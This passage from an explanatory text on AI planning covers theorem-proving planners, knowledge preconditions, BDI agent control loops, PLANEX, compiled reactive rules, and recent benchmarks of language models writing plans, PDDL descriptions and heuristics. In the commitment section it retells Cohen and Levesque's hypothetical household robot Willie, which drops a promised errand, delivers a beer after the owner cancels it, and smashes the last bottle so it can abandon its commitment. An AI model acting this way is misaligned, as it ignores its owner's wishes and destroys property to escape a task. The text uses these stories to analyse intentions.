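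So a robot can sometimes guarantee success with an inaccurate description, as long as it has a correct bound on the error. The model then gives a range of possible results for each action, and the plan has to work for all of them, like a program that has to work whatever its environment does. Green also saw an advantage in simple, inaccurate axioms because they can lead to shorter proofs.

The procedure of pushing, looking, comparing and planning again is itself a program with a test and a loop. Green devised it, and QA3 provided only the plans used within it, so the planner automated just part of the programming. Green thought that one could formalise the whole process, including the calls to the theorem prover, but he had not tried.

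A defender of the comparison can reply that programs also run on imperfect machines. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues found a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In their tests, no value could exceed a billion, so the program gives the right numbers up to 701,408,733 but can't produce the next one, 1,134,903,170. The program's addition instruction is correct for whole numbers in general, but not for that machine. A proof that a program is correct also depends on a model of the computer, so the program can still fail if the computer runs out of memory or a component breaks.

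This reply shows that the difference is one of degree, but a large one. Manufacturers build processors to conform to a definition, and people rely on billions of instructions in a row without checking any of them. Engineers can do something similar for robots by fencing off the floor and clamping every part in a known position. Green's robot worked on an uneven floor with no grip on the objects it pushed, so it had to check its position after a single action.

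### Tests that an agent cannot make

The premise that plans and programs both consist of primitive operations seems the safest of the three, but it is less safe when a plan contains tests. In the technical-report version of *How to Clear a Block*, Manna and Waldinger (1986) treat planning as an application of automated deduction. They wanted a logic from which a system could derive only plans that an agent can carry out.

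Their example of what can go wrong concerns a monkey facing two closed boxes. One contains a banana and the other a bomb, which will explode if the monkey goes near it. The monkey wants the banana but doesn't know which box it is in, so the problem should have no solution. Yet in the logic that Green used, one can easily prove that there is a state in which the monkey has the banana, because it will have the banana either after going to box a or after going to box b. The proof yields a plan to go to box a if going there would give the monkey the banana, and otherwise to go to box b.

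The logic is correct. The proof produces two possible answers, and the test that decides between them is the claim that the prover cancelled to combine them, as in Green's rule of thumb for conditional plans. In Green's example, the robot takes action i and then tests whether it is at b, the place where it would be standing. The monkey, however, would have to test a state that doesn't exist yet, and it can bring that state about only by walking up to a box that may contain a bomb.

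Ordinary programs make such tests all the time. A chess program tries a move on a copy of the board, examines the result and discards the copy if the move is bad. The copy uses a little memory, and the program remains free to choose another move. The monkey can't copy the room. Agents share this limitation with programs that act on something outside themselves. If a program sends a letter to find out whether it should, the test itself has sent the letter.

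Manna and Waldinger's remedy is plan theory, in which a plan can't refer to states, so a test always concerns the state the agent is in when it reaches the test. This restriction excludes the monkey's plan, but doesn't by itself exclude "if the banana is in box a, go to box a; otherwise, go to box b". That test concerns only the present state, but the monkey can't make it while the boxes are closed.

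Another remedy is to give actions and tests *knowledge preconditions*, which specify what the agent must know to carry them out. Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI, worked out a logic for this around 1980. His example is a safe that opens when someone dials its combination. "Dial the combination" correctly describes what to do, but it doesn't help an agent who doesn't know the number. In Moore's logic, such an agent must first find it out, for example by reading it from a piece of paper.

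A planner can represent an agent's knowledge as the set of states consistent with everything the agent has observed. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every one of these states. It can perform an action safely if the action's preconditions hold in all of them, and it can use a test only if it knows whether the condition is true by the time it reaches the test. The monkey's set contains two states, one with the banana in box a and one with the banana in box b, so the monkey can't use the test "is the banana in box a?". Suppose the bomb ticks and the monkey can hear from where it stands which box the sound comes from. Listening then rules out one of the two states, and a plan to listen and then go to the silent box works in both cases.

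If the second box were merely empty, the monkey could get the banana without knowing which box held it, by going to one box and then the other. Michie's robot likewise avoids a test by bringing objects from both boxes to the door.

Keeping track of knowledge makes planning much harder, because the planner has to search through sets of states instead of single states. The three-block world has 22 states, but more than four million sets of states.

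Plans with knowledge preconditions are still essentially like programs, because programs can't test everything that can be defined either. "This program will eventually stop" has a precise definition, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can test it correctly in every case. Researchers in program synthesis therefore distinguish between the language of a specification, which may refer to anything, and the language of the program, which may use only operations that the computer can perform, often listed in a grammar. A planner needs a similar list for the agent, and it has to include the observations the agent can make as well as its movements. The premise about primitive operations holds when observations are included.

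### When nobody can check for interference

Another objection applies to the whole procedure rather than a single premise. To combine two plans, a planner has to know whether a step in one will spoil the other. In STRIPS this is easy, because the planner only has to check the step's delete list for the relevant fact. Pollock thinks an agent in a complicated world can't rely on such lists.

Suppose an agent plans to keep medicine cold in the fridge and also to warm the room with an electric heater. If the heater and the fridge share a circuit and together overload it, the fridge will lose power and the medicine will spoil. No sensible description of switching on a heater mentions medicine, and whether the circuit overloads depends on the wiring, the fuse and what else is switched on, so the agent has to work out the conflict from its general knowledge.

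If the agent's knowledge is in the kind of logic that QA3 used, the search for a conflict may never end when there is none, just as QA3's search for a proof could go on for ever. A planner that must rule out every conflict before it proposes a plan may therefore never propose even a good one.

According to Pollock's *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), practical uses of planning are confined to narrow domains with fixed goals, where people can supply all the relevant information in advance. He built an experimental planner for less restricted conditions. It reasons *defeasibly* rather than searching a space of possible plans. Reasoning defeasibly means drawing conclusions that may later have to be withdrawn, such as that two plans don't interfere.

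Programmers face this difficulty too. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no procedure can tell, for all programs, whether one part will ever change a value that another part relies on. Programmers deal with this by using languages that restrict what one part of a program can do to another, much as STRIPS restricts what an action can do, or by putting the parts together, testing the result and fixing what goes wrong. HACKER took the second approach. Pollock's planner also takes it, but looks for faults by reasoning rather than by running the plan.

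Pollock's objection therefore counts against one idea of "automatic" programming, in which a machine takes in descriptions of the goal, the agent's capabilities and the world, and returns a finished plan that is guaranteed to be correct. It doesn't show that planning is different from programming. Propositional planners fit this idea because their problems have finitely many states and, given enough time, they can always check for conflicts. A planner with richer knowledge is also a computer program, but its answer may never become final.

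### A program for the world as described

Means-end reasoning is not automatic programming if that means that a planner does everything a programmer does, or that its plans are as reliable as a program running on a good computer. Green had to write the loop that made his robot's plans useful, and an ordinary planner never has to find a loop.

In a more limited sense, a planner does construct a program. The program's instructions are the agent's actions and observations, and the agent's world model defines what those instructions do. The program may be as simple as a list of six moves. If the planner is sound, the program is correct for the starting states that the specification covers, assuming the model is right. This is more than an analogy, because planning can also produce ordinary programs. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues found their sorting program by treating sorting as a planning problem.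 In this limited sense, even the faulty plan that follows from the misprint in Wooldridge's slides is a correct program for an arm that still holds a block after putting it down.

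## Agents that plan while they act

The loop that Green wrote around QA3 serves one goal at a time. An agent that runs for longer also has to decide what to plan for and when to give up. *Practical Reasoning Agents* builds a loop for such an agent in stages. In an early version, the agent repeats six steps:

1. Observe the world.
2. Revise its beliefs to fit the observation.
3. Generate options, which are goals it could pursue given its beliefs and current intentions.
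4. Filter the options. The agent commits itself to those that remain, and they become its intentions.
5. Call the planner to find a plan for the intentions.
6. Carry out the whole plan.

Generating and filtering options is deliberation, and the planner does the means-end reasoning.

### What an intention settles

For Bratman, an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who merely wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that against other things they want to do. Once they intend to play, they normally treat the matter as settled and use means-end reasoning to work out details such as how to get to the court in time. The intention also rules out conflicting ones, such as seeing the dentist at the same hour. If the bus doesn't come, the player looks for another way to get there. Someone who hadn't settled the question might plan the whole trip and then decide to stay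 at home.

An agent that intends to do something does not adopt every consequence it expects as a further goal. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt, but if an anaesthetic prevents the pain, the patient doesn't look for another way to feel it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, model this with a logic that separates intentions from beliefs and goals. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They represent an agent's intentions by a set of possible worlds, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them. The set may include a world where the filling is painless, even if the agent believes that no filling is painless, so the agent can intend the filling without intending the pain.

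### Checking the plan after each action

The simple loop fails if something goes wrong while the agent carries out its plan. Suppose the arm is building the tower of A on B on C and has just put A on the table when a child puts a fourth block, D, on C. The arm won't observe anything until the plan ends, so it still tries to stack B on C. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considers such behaviour acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

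The next version of the loop carries out one action at a time. After each action, the agent observes the world, revises its beliefs and tests whether the rest of the plan is still correct. If it isn't, the agent calls the planner again. The test covers all the remaining steps, so the arm detects D before it picks up B, and the new plan begins by removing D. However, the agent still carries out the first action of a new plan without observing the world again, although the world may have changed during planning.

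An agent can also recover from many surprises without a new plan. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey while it carried out plans from STRIPS. They thought that making a new plan after every step would take too much computation. Instead, PLANEX stores a *kernel* for each step, which is the set of facts that must hold for the plan to succeed from that step onwards. Each row of the earlier goal-regression table for the Sussman anomaly is a kernel.

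After each action, PLANEX starts from the goal and works backwards through the kernels until it finds one that is true. It then carries out the action that belongs to that kernel. Suppose the arm has just put C on the table in the six-step plan for the anomaly:

| What has happened in the meantime | Latest kernel that holds | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | The one for Pickup(B) | Picks up B |
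| A child has put B on C | The one for Pickup(A) | Skips two steps and picks up A |
| A child has built the whole tower | The goal itself | Stops |
| A child has put D on C | None | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

If B later slips off C and lands on the table, the kernel for Pickup(B) becomes true again and the arm repeats that step. PLANEX can also correct some poor plans. If STRIPS has included an action and then another that undoes it, PLANEX skips both, because a later kernel is already true before the first action runs.

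PLANEX can make further repairs because it works with a version of the plan in which variables replace many of the names. Suppose the robot is going through a second room into a third and finds the last door locked. PLANEX may be able to give the variables new values and repeat the first part of the plan, so that the robot goes through a fourth room instead.

### How long to keep an intention

An agent that checks only its plan can change that plan but not its goal. It has *blind commitment*, which means it keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved that intention. If the child walks off with block C, the arm can't build the tower, but the loop can only call the planner again.

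An agent with *single-minded commitment* also drops an intention if it believes that achieving it has become impossible. Its loop tests for success and impossibility before each action, and the agent returns to deliberation if it finds either. The test for success is useful even when the plan is still correct. If a robot is on its way to fetch you a beer and you get one yourself, its plan would still end with you having a beer, but the test lets the robot stop because you already have one.

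*Practical Reasoning Agents* defines *open-minded commitment* as keeping an intention for as long as the agent believes it is possible. This definition hardly distinguishes it from single-minded commitment, but the difference is clearer in the agent's control loop. An open-minded agent generates and filters its options again after every action, so it can drop an intention that is still possible but no longer worth pursuing.

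Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to specify when an agent can drop its goals. *Practical Reasoning Agents* quotes their three stories about a household robot called Willie. In the first, Willie agrees to fetch a beer but still has not brought it twenty minutes later. It explains that it intended to get one but then decided to do something else. In the second, the manufacturer has made Willie more committed. Its owner asks for a beer and then changes their mind, but Willie brings it anyway. In the third, after further changes to Willie, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes the bottle on the way back and leaves. It explains that it must drop a commitment once achieving it is impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

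| Commitment | A more attractive task comes up | The owner says "never mind" | The last bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Brings the beer | Brings the beer | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | Brings the beer | Brings the beer | Gives up |
| Open-minded | May switch to the other task | Can give up | Gives up |

An open-minded agent can behave like the unreliable Willie if its filter gives no extra weight to existing intentions. The overcommitted Willie needs what Cohen and Levesque call a relativised commitment. As Rao and Georgeff describe it, this also lets the agent drop its goal when a specified condition holds, which here would be that the owner no longer wants the beer.

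When Willie smashes the bottle, it still meets the definition of single-minded commitment. But an agent that only runs the single-minded loop wouldn't smash it, because every action comes from a plan for its intention, and no correct plan for delivering the last beer includes destroying it. Willie must have another reason to act, such as a separate goal of having no commitments left. Bratman's account also excludes the smashing, since an intention to deliver the beer rules out an intention to destroy it. Single-minded commitment only determines when an agent may drop a goal, so the planner or the filter has to restrict what the agent does before then.

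### When to think again

An agent that deliberates after every action may have little time left to pursue its goals. The last version of the loop in *Practical Reasoning Agents* therefore adds a quick test of whether to deliberate. Ideally, the agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know that for certain without deliberating, so the test has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, and it is worthwhile only if it takes much less time than deliberating.

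David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested two policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. *Bold* agents never stopped to reconsider their intentions, while *cautious* agents did so after every action. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, since they abandoned hopeless goals and noticed new opportunities. This advantage could shrink if planning took a long time. How often an agent should reconsider its intentions therefore depends partly on how fast it can plan.

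### Plans from a library

To save computation, most BDI systems don't plan from scratch. In the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), for example, step 5 of the loop selects a plan from a library written by people. Each plan has a goal, a context in which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. The library also limits deliberation, because an agent's options include only goals for which it has a plan.

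Choosing a plan is quick because the agent only compares the current goal and situation with the stored ones. The agent has some flexibility, since it chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. But the programmer has already dealt with interference between goals by ordering the subgoals. The recipe for a tower in *Practical Reasoning Agents* puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Suppose the programmer had listed these subgoals in the opposite order, and A starts on B. The agent finds A already in place and goes on to putting B on C. It puts A on the table to clear B, and finishes the recipe with A still there. If it assumes that completing a plan achieves the goal, it will count the tower as built.

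Kaelbling (1988) writes in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* that Georgeff and Amy Lansky's "reactive planning", the approach behind PRS, is "really not planning at all". She describes it as running human-written plans that contain many conditions.

The main drawback of relying on a plan library is that the agent can't handle situations its designers didn't foresee. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, add that a library covering every conceivable situation would be so large that it would lose some of its speed advantage.

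Hybrid systems use a stored plan from the library if one applies and otherwise call a planner. *Planning in BDI agents* describes two ways to use the planner. The agent can plan for the goal itself, or it can plan to bring about the conditions under which a stored plan applies. For example, if the library has a plan for stacking one clear block on another but none for clearing a block, the planner only has to work out how to clear the blocks, which may be a much smaller problem than the original one.

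In other respects, a hybrid requires more work from its programmers. They have to describe the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions, which an agent that only follows recipes doesn't need. They also have to state goals as conditions on the world. "Do the evening round" may be enough to select a recipe, but a planner can't work towards it unless the programmers specify what should be true afterwards.

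Meneguzzi and colleagues replaced the means-end reasoning of an existing agent model, X-BDI, with a general planner called Graphplan. The planner takes as input the agent's beliefs, capabilities and selected desires. It works out which facts could be true after each step and which of those facts can't be true together. It searches for a plan only once all the goal facts could be true together.

In X-BDI, the agent adopts the set of desires it most prefers among those for which Graphplan finds a plan. It therefore starts means-end reasoning before it chooses its goals. This prevents it from committing to something it can't do, but it may have to plan for several sets of desires and then pursue only one.

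An agent can also build a library from its own plans. Fikes and colleagues had STRIPS save its plans with variables in place of particular boxes and rooms, and use whole plans or parts of them as single steps in later ones. Replacing the names carelessly causes errors. Suppose a plan pushes one box to a first place and another box to a second. If both variables stood for the same box, the plan would seem to leave that box in both places. The program therefore records, as a condition on the plan's result, that the two boxes must be different for the first to still be in its place.

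Fikes and colleagues tested plan reuse on five problems in an environment with seven rooms and eight doors. Reusing plans reduced the total time for the second problem from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds, and for the fourth from about 14 minutes to less than 5, but it saved only half a minute on the third. The fifth took eleven steps, and STRIPS couldn't solve it without stored plans. They designed the sequence to demonstrate reuse, so the results show how much it can help when later problems resemble earlier ones, but not how often that happens.

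### Goals compiled before the agent runs

In *Integrating planning and reactive control*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1989) find planning an attractive way to program because it shifts much of the reasoning to the machine, but too inefficient to use everywhere. Kaelbling proposed doing the reasoning before the agent starts. She argued that most of what any agent does is routine and doesn't need a general planner.

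In Leslie Kaelbling's language Gapps, a programmer writes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to more specific ones. A compiler turns these into condition-action pairs, then turns the pairs into a digital circuit. On each cycle, the circuit outputs the action of the first pair whose condition is true. This takes a short, fixed time, so a robot controlled by the circuit can react quickly to what its sensors detect.

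To combine two goals, the compiler keeps only actions that serve both. If a robot needs a hammer and a saw from different rooms, there may be no such action, because it has to go to one room for the hammer and another for the saw. The programmer has to add a rule that the robot fetches the nearer tool first and holds on to it while fetching the other. As with a plan library, a person has done part of the means-end reasoning. Kaelbling guarantees that every action in a program compiled to achieve a condition is consistent with that condition eventually becoming true, but not that the action makes progress toward it. She found no good definition of progress that applied to every domain.

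The compiler can also serve as a planner. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, give it a general rule that passes a goal backwards through every possible action, up to a fixed number of steps. In their example, the goal is to have block A on B and B on C within two moves, where one move takes a block from one place to another. The resulting program has five pairs, each consisting of a condition and an action. One pair says that if B is on C, and A and B are clear, the robot can put A on B. Another allows it to put A on the table in the same situation, provided there is still time to put it back. The program has no action for the starting state of the Sussman anomaly, because solving it takes three moves.

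Allowing more moves covers more situations but makes the program larger. With ten blocks, the arm and blocks have about 105 million possible states. The compiler can group states under one condition, but Kaelbling thought an earlier proposal for plans that cover every starting situation was impractical because the plans were too large. A planner that runs while the agent acts only has to deal with the agent's current situation. It also uses what the agent has learned since the designers finished their work, but the agent may have to wait for a plan.

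The two methods can work side by side. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot that has to reach a room by a certain time. If the planner has found a route, the robot takes the first step. If there is no route yet and time is running out, it drives in the general direction of the room. Otherwise it sits still and waits for the planner. The planner also monitors the facts its plan depends on and starts again if any of them becomes false, which addresses the problem of acting on an old observation. If the world changes too quickly, the planner may never finish, and the robot then has to rely on its simple reactions.

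### Where the goal is

Another of their robots has three goals, in order of priority: not to crash, to get a block into a certain room, and not to bother people. It can push the block or ask someone to move it. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position to push it without touching a wall. No action serves all three goals, so the robot gives up the least important one and asks for help. As soon as someone has moved the block out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler does all the reasoning about goals before the robot runs, so the running robot only checks conditions and outputs actions.

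| Design | The goal while the agent acts | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner in the loop | A condition that the planner receives as input | Supply another condition |
| Plan library | Often just a label for selecting a plan | Select another label, or write new plans |
| Compiled rules | No separate item; its effects are spread over the conditions and actions | Compile the rules again |

Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a goal that is fixed in this way *static*. They regard it as only a specification, so saying that the agent has the goal adds little, although it may help the designer. *Dynamic* goals can change while the agent runs, and compiled agents can have them in a limited form. For example, a robot with the static goal of following orders can treat each order as more sensor information. The rules for recognising every type of order then have to be compiled in advance.

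An observer can't always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it reasons about goals. Let i be the agent's current information and g₀ its static goals. A designer can write the choice of action as f′(g, i), where g is a dynamic goal that the agent works out from i and g₀. Because g₀ never changes, there is always a function f(i) that gives the same actions and has no goal as an input.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein define dynamic goals by the information that a part of the machine carries. A part carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which that part has its present value. It has p as a goal if it carries the information that p would be enough for the agent's fixed top-level goal. This definition explains subgoals. If opening a drawer is enough to get food, and getting food is enough for the top-level goal, then opening the drawer is also a goal. But the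 definition counts too many things as goals. If a standing tower is enough for the top-level goal, then so is a standing tower in a burning house, which would make the burning house part of a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that, in the extreme case, a contradiction always counts as a goal, and they set such trivial goals aside. Bratman's notion of intention avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent has settled on and will try to bring about.

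## Language models that write plans, world models and planners

The planners described so far were designed to find plans by searching or by proving theorems. Developers instead train large language models to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and computer code, and usually train them further to follow instructions and to work through problems in writing before they answer.

In means-end reasoning, a language model can write the plan itself, the problem description a planner works from, or part of the planner. How much a mistake matters depends on which of these the model writes. A wrong plan is easy to detect, but a wrong description of the world is not. A bad heuristic in the planner may only slow the search down.

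### Writing the plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, whose blocks-world problems have at most five blocks, and the language models of the time couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help other programs to plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, find that this is no longer true of the best models. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems of each kind, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The blocks-world problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a checklist of common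 mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

The program VAL checked the language models' plans against the definition of correctness given earlier. The last column of the table gives the results after the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
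|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a section of the 2023 competition. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a later version added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model and the newest system tested.

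The totals combine very different results on different kinds of problem. In one kind, an agent walks along a one-way corridor, picks up spanners on the way, and uses each spanner to tighten one nut at the far end. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But on problems that require coordinating several planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best when the plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

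In its written reasoning about the blocks world, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers, the simple strategy described earlier. If this reasoning accurately reflects how the model plans, it is carrying out a general method for the blocks world and writing down the steps, with little search for a plan.

The language models also need far more computing power. The classical planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. The comparison accepts any valid plan, regardless of length. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan, because no method that relies on a language model's output alone can guarantee one.

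VAL rejects any invalid plan a language model writes, as long as the PDDL description is accurate. But if the language model fails to produce a valid plan, the user doesn't learn whether one exists. A classical planner can establish that none exists by examining every reachable state.

Developers can also train a much smaller model specifically to write plans. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports near-perfect results for a version of gemma2-9b, a model with about nine billion parameters, on problems similar to its training examples. Such problems are an easier test than ones much larger than any in training.

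### What changing the names tests

A language model's training text contains many discussions of how to stack blocks, so names such as "stack" and "clear" might let it produce a plausible plan by following familiar examples, without working out what each action does. To test this, researchers replace the names with meaningless ones. Pickup(x), for example, might become vq(x), and its preconditions might become rt(x), lm(x) and zk. The preconditions, add lists and delete lists are otherwise unchanged. A classical planner only compares symbols, so its results don't change.

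Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of its 245 solved problems when the names changed, and GPT-5 lost 53 of 205. Language models therefore use the meanings of names, though the strongest one in the comparison relies on them much less than earlier models did. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words).

A model that does well on renamed problems may still be relying on recall, because it can recognise a problem from its structure. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds, including the blocks world and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze, but it never identified the other four. Renaming lowered its total by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the kinds it often recognised and from 141 to 134 for the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost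 more on the kinds it didn't recognise.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, changed the names gradually. They gave 40 small blocks-world problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older and weaker model, and replaced an increasing share of the names of facts and actions:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| A quarter | 25 |
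| Half | 19 |
| Three quarters | 15 |
| All | 16 |

The model always gave an answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or whose preconditions didn't hold. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the overall fall is fairly clear.

Debnath and colleagues also found that a heuristic that ignores delete lists predicts the length of the shortest plan well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 over three kinds of problem. The heuristic gives the same value whatever the names are, so it can't predict how names affect a language model's performance. Someone who wants to send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a classical planner therefore also needs to know how that model performs.

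These experiments show that names matter but not exactly why. People would also find it harder to plan with names like vq, rt and lm, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason about actions.

### Writing the problem description

Most people who want a plan don't have a PDDL file, but they can describe their problem in ordinary language. A language model can translate that description into PDDL, and a classical planner can then search for a plan.

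*PDDLCoder* (2026) compares this approach with having a language model write the plan directly. In one set of tests with DeepSeek v4 Flash, direct planning worked better than every translation system except PDDLCoder, though this ranking didn't always hold for other models. With more than 100 objects, direct planning with step-by-step reasoning failed because the model left out necessary actions or refused to write a plan. PDDLCoder used far more input text than the other translation systems because it repeatedly reads back PDDL files and plans. But once PDDLCoder has produced a PDDL description, a planner can reuse it without the language model.

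A planner can also help correct the translation. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the planner's error messages go back to the language model, which repairs the part of the description that caused them. On three kinds of problem, this system succeeded more often than commercial language models that wrote plans directly.

Such error messages can point to a missing definition or a goal that no plan reaches, but they can't reveal a description that is consistent and wrong. For example, the misprint in Wooldridge's slides wouldn't cause a planner to report an error. VAL would accept the resulting plan too, because it checks plans against the same description. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the description with the world.

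### Learning the rules by acting

An agent can make that comparison itself if it can act and observe the results. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, a system that learns the rules of puzzle games in this way. The language model GPT-4o writes TheoryCoder's world model as a Python program that takes a state of the game and a move and predicts the next state.

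TheoryCoder works as follows:

1. It makes up to ten random moves and records what happens.
2. GPT-4o receives this record, the starting state, a list of possible moves and a short description of the game, and writes the first version of the program.
3. A classical planner makes an outline plan from general actions that people have written in PDDL, such as pushing a box into a hole.
4. For each step of the outline, a search tries out moves in the Python program until it finds a sequence with the required effect.
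5. TheoryCoder makes these moves in the real game. If the plan fails, GPT-4o receives the differences between the predicted and the actual states and revises the program.

If there are no differences to learn from, TheoryCoder tries other general actions whose preconditions hold and looks for wrong predictions there.

One of the games is a version of Baba Is You, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words into sentences. If the words "rock", "is" and "flag" line up, every rock turns into a flag. When TheoryCoder formed this sentence, a flag appeared where the first program had predicted a rock, and GPT-4o added code for the change.

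Another level took four revisions. The player has to push rocks into a substance called goop, which removes both the rock and the goop. GPT-4o's first revision made only the rock disappear. The second made the goop disappear when the player's character touched it. The third made an irrelevant change to the flag, and the fourth was correct.

For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues had o1, a model designed for harder reasoning, write the moves directly. They allowed it up to six attempts at each level and gave it the results of its earlier attempts.

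| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Calls to o1 | Solved by TheoryCoder | Calls to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 17 | 2 |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 13 | 7 |

TheoryCoder needed so few calls because one program usually works for many levels. Without any changes, its program for Baba Is You also solved all 40 levels of another version of the game.

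Not knowing the rules explains little of o1's failure in Baba Is You. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it the correct rules and a winning outline plan for each level, it still solved only 9 of the 13. But GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so we can't infer from the comparison how well the best current models would do if they wrote the moves themselves.

People also did more of the work than the table suggests. They wrote the general actions in advance, and the one for Sokoban includes the effect that no box is stuck. Without this effect, the planner could put one box in a hole while pushing another into a corner, where the player can never retrieve it. So the researchers had already dealt with the main way the goals interfere, as someone writing a plan library does.

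The learned program is tested against the game only on the moves TheoryCoder makes. It may be wrong about everything else, and a failed plan may be the first sign of this. In a game, the player can restart the level, but elsewhere an agent that loses its only rock while learning about goop might not be able to try again.

### Writing a heuristic

A language model can also write part of the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics, the functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. This is automatic programming in the literal sense, because the result is an ordinary Python program.

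For each kind of problem, Corrêa and colleagues gave the language model the PDDL description, two example problems, heuristics for two other kinds of problem and some of the planner's code. They asked it for a heuristic 25 times with the same prompt and ran each heuristic on 99 training problems, with five minutes for each problem. They kept the heuristic that solved the most problems and ran it on 90 test problems, most of them much larger. The biggest blocks-world problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

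The search only applies actions whose preconditions hold and only stops at a state that meets the goal, so every plan it returns is correct for the given description, and nobody has to verify the heuristic. A poor heuristic can still make the search take too long, and a heuristic program that crashes produces no plan. Testing on the training problems filters out such programs.

The best heuristics came from DeepSeek-R1. With them, Pyperplan, a slow planner written for teaching, solved 373 of 720 test problems. It solved 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that ignores delete lists. Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 324 with the best of six standard heuristics and 371 with a heuristic learned for each kind of problem. The 200 heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 cost about six dollars in total.

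The spanner problems show how a heuristic for one kind of problem can do better than a general one. If we ignore delete lists, the agent never stops being at the places it has passed, and a single spanner can tighten every nut, so the estimate doesn't reflect the loss when the agent walks past a spanner it will need. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if too few spanners are left. It solved 70 of the 90 spanner problems, while every standard heuristic solved 30. But on problems about robots painting floor tiles, it solved only 4, while FF solved 10.

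*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems that are awkward to state in PDDL. A Rust program describes what can happen next in each state, and a language model writes the heuristic, also in Rust. In many cases, the results matched those of the best numeric planners.

Tom Silver and colleagues asked a language model for a Python program that solves every problem of one kind without search. This is called generalised planning, and some systems, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, do it without a language model. A wrong program can return a wrong plan, so its plans need a validator. Corrêa and colleagues point out that for some kinds of problem, such as Sokoban, no simple method produces plans efficiently. A heuristic can still help with these problems because the planner still searches for a plan.

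### Repairing a heuristic from its mistakes

A score on 99 training problems doesn't show why a heuristic failed, so in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) gave the language model a specific mistake to fix.

The aim was heuristics good enough for *hill climbing*, which moves to a state with a lower estimate at every step and never goes back. Hill climbing gets stuck if no next state has a lower estimate. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, the estimate that ignores delete lists falls when the arm picks up B, but none of the possible next moves lowers it further, so hill climbing stops before reaching the goal.

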